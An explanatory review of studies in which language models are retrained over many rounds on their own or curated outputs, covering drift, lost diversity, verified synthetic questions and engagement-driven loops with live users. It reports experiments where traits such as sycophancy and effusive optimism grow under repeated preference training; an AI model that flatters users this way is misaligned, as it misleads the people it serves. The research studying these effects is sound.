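Four studies retrained language models for at least five rounds. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) examined which properties of human text make a loop drift. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trait such as sycophancy (flattering users) grows when models learn from their predecessors. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) trained a model on its own solutions to math problems. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had models generate new questions for their own training.

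| Study | Models | Rounds | Selector | Human data in later rounds | Each round starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovač and colleagues | Four base models, 1–1.7 billion parameters | 20 | None | New texts each round, in varying shares | A fresh base model |
| Roe and colleagues | Qwen3 and Llama 3, up to 70 billion | At least 20 in the longest runs | None, or a rule that prefers the newer model | None | The initial or the previous model |
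| Qin and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 6 | Answer key | No human solutions | The previous model |
| Luo and colleagues | Five models, 1.7–8 billion | 5, or 9 in one run | Program that looks for useful questions | The original human set | The same base model |

The first study has no curator, so it shows the drift that curation would add to. In each round, Kovač and colleagues added 4,000 texts to a growing pool, some from the current model and the rest from people, and trained the next model on a sample of the pool. With one collection of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when a sixteenth of the added texts were synthetic. The losses grew at an eighth and a quarter, then levelled off from a half upwards. With tweets by US senators the losses were small, while with Wikipedia text they were largest at intermediate shares of synthetic text.

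To explain these differences, the researchers ran 1,600 loops on 800 clusters of similar texts, with 75% or 87.5% human data. Losses tended to be smaller when the human texts were of high quality and varied in meaning, and larger when the texts were long or varied in wording. The researchers measured variety in wording with self-BLEU, a score that rises as texts share more phrases, so the result on wording holds only if they inverted the score.

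Models trained on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia together drifted separately in each domain. Only three of the 21 statistically significant effects linked the human texts of one domain to losses in another. With 72 possible links of this kind, about three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

Neutral political tweets gradually replaced extreme ones from both sides. Random loss would not consistently push tweets in one direction, so this shift probably comes from the models' own tendencies and imperfect fitting. In an experiment with a curator, a similar shift could be mistaken for the curator's effect.

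Roe and colleagues also began without selection. They gave models one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism, misanthropy and sycophancy, then trained each new model to imitate its predecessor's answers. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the trait should stay at the same strength. In the experiments, it mostly did when each round used 250 or 1,000 answers, and it often faded with fewer. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, the trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs. Optimism had grown in one of the runs that used answers, but ten repetitions with the same seed model and new random choices never reproduced the growth.

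### Several rounds of preference training

The results changed when Roe and colleagues added a preference using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. After the first rounds, the preferred answer in every pair came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model, which simulated users who always prefer the newer model.

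Optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew in most settings, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous model, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the initial model. Like RLHF, DPO penalizes moving away from a reference model, which here is the model at the start of the round. With a fixed reward r and penalty strength β, t rounds that each continue from the last therefore reweight the initial model's output probabilities by e^(t·r/β), while rounds that restart never go beyond e^(r/β).

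Restarting would not give the same protection to a loop that trains directly on curated outputs, because the data already reflect earlier curation. Ferbach and colleagues' eight-cluster loop collapsed even though it trained a new network every round.

Roe and colleagues measured the branching factor of the models' outputs, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more continuations. It rose at first along with optimism and fell in the runs where the text became incoherent. Reward variance can also rise before it falls, but the branching factor also counts variety that the preference ignores.

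Qin and colleagues selected a model's solutions to math problems by whether the final answer was correct. They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on human solutions to problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. In each round, the model wrote 10 or 50 solutions per problem. A program checked the final answers against an answer key and made up to five pairs, each with one right and one wrong solution. They then used DPO to train the previous round's model further on these pairs.

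Accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points on GSM8K and by 2 to 4 points on MATH, and mostly peaked between the fourth and sixth rounds. This matches the prediction that the average reward rises. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 50 attempts hardly changed, so training mainly increased the frequency of correct solutions the model could already produce. This also fits the theory, in which selection cannot add anything the model never produces.

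If a right solution counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance across all solutions is a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from about 60% to 71%, so the variance fell from 0.24 to 0.21. On MATH, accuracy rose but stayed below 20%, so the variance rose slightly. Both changes follow from the gain in accuracy and don't measure how varied the solutions are.

The diversity of solutions, measured by wording and meaning, fell in every round of ordinary training. The diversity of correct solutions fell by 43.8% on the easiest problems, which the model solved in at least 80% of attempts, and by 19.7% on the hardest. The theory of selection does not predict this, because all correct solutions get the same reward and selection has the least effect where nearly every solution is already correct.

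Two differences between the theory and the experiment could explain the extra loss. The theory assumes unlimited data, but the experiment used only five pairs per problem. The theory also treats each prompt as having its own distribution, while a neural network uses the same parameters for thousands of problems, so a style favored on hard problems can spread to easy ones. Small samples cannot be the whole explanation, because the loss was worse with 50 solutions per problem than with 10.

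Imperfect fitting may also contribute, though it is hard to predict whether it will reduce or increase variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, can leave the model's outputs with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the dataset.

Choosing different pairs can prevent the loss of diversity. When Qin and colleagues kept solutions from all earlier rounds and picked pairs that differed as much as possible, diversity held steady or rose. With 50 solutions per problem, accuracy on GSM8K was 72.2%, compared with 71.8% for ordinary selection. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the preference rule to favor rare but good answers over common but poor ones, which works against the human preference for familiar text.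 Diversity rose by 74.6% for stories and 45.6% for invented personal profiles, while the answers won about as many quality comparisons as before.

### New questions with verified answers

Checking a model's answers does not establish which questions it should be trained on. Luo and colleagues compared several ways of producing questions, and used GPT-5-mini, a stronger outside model, to verify the answers in all their synthetic data. In every round, they added the new data to the original human set and fine-tuned the same base model again.

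After five rounds, models trained with two standard ways of generating questions were more accurate on average than the initial models. But they scored 0.5 to 0.9 points below models trained on the human set alone, even though the answers had been verified. ToEdit, which replaces predictable tokens, ended within 0.3 points of human data alone, and the researchers' own method, KITE, ended 0.7 to 1.0 points above human data alone. KITE directs the model to write questions about its weak skills, then keeps the questions for which the model gives several different but plausible answers.

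An average score can hide losses on some types of problem. After fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic data, a Llama model got better at GSM8K problems about data and money, which it already handled well, and worse at algebra and scheduling. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model without guidance writes too many questions on topics it already handles well. A person who checks only the answers would miss this imbalance.

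In a nine-round run, KITE's accuracy rose in every round by shrinking amounts. The run was not a clean test of the theory because GPT-5-mini added outside information, the original human data remained in the training set, and restarting from the base model kept errors in the parameters from carrying over. Accuracy also measures quality, not how varied the answers are. A separate experiment on Wikipedia text came closer to measuring variety. Perplexity on human-written text rose from each model to the next when the training data came from ordinary sampling, but stayed stable with KITE.

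### Loops with live users

*IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published case to a curated loop with real people, a system that ByteDance runs in a chat assistant with hundreds of millions of users. A generator model suggests opening questions to people who have not yet typed anything, and a ranking model learns from users' behaviour to predict which suggestions will start a conversation. The developers periodically use the ranking model's scores to select among the generator's own suggestions, then train the generator on the results with DPO.

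The study compared generators trained on data from three successive periods. For each generator, the table gives the predicted appeal of its suggestions relative to those from a simple prompt, and a measure of how many topics its suggestions covered.

| Period of the training data | Gain in predicted appeal | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 6.25 |
| Middle | 70% | 6.14 |
| Latest | 80% | 5.28 |

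Appeal rises and variety falls, as expected in a curated loop. Zheng and colleagues likewise attribute the narrowing to a ranker that favours a small set of high-scoring interests. But the latest ranker scored all three generators, which gives an advantage to the generator trained on its choices. Users' interests may also have changed between the periods. The number of topics also doesn't measure reward variance, since users could like several topics equally.

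The developers also tried to counter the narrowing by rewarding variety within each list during selection and mixing in suggestions from another language model. When they left these outside suggestions out of the preference training, the topic measure fell to 3.20 and the gain in appeal was only 34%. The outside suggestions raised appeal as well as variety, probably because they included good questions that the generator rarely produced. In the theory, by contrast, reference data limit how far a curator can raise the reward.

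In live tests lasting more than a month, users clicked on the new suggestions about 9.4% more often than on those from the existing system. (The abstract gives this figure as 94.25%, but the units in the results table are thousandths.) The test shows that real users preferred the finished system, but not that their preference grew with each round, because the figures for the three periods come from the ranker.

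*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) followed real users for longer. Its developers produced 15 successive versions of a conversational model between January 2024 and April 2025, the last eight after public release. They evaluated the versions with live tests, human comparisons and reward models, and report sustained gains in engagement. These gains are consistent with the predicted rise in reward but give no information about reward variance, and many things besides curation can change between versions of a commercial product.

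People can also add variety when they contribute their own work. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) studied how stories changed over successive iterations in networks of people, AI systems or both. Diversity declined in the AI-only networks but rose in the mixed ones, which had the most varied stories by the end. The experiment did not retrain a model, and its participants contributed to the stories instead of only selecting them.
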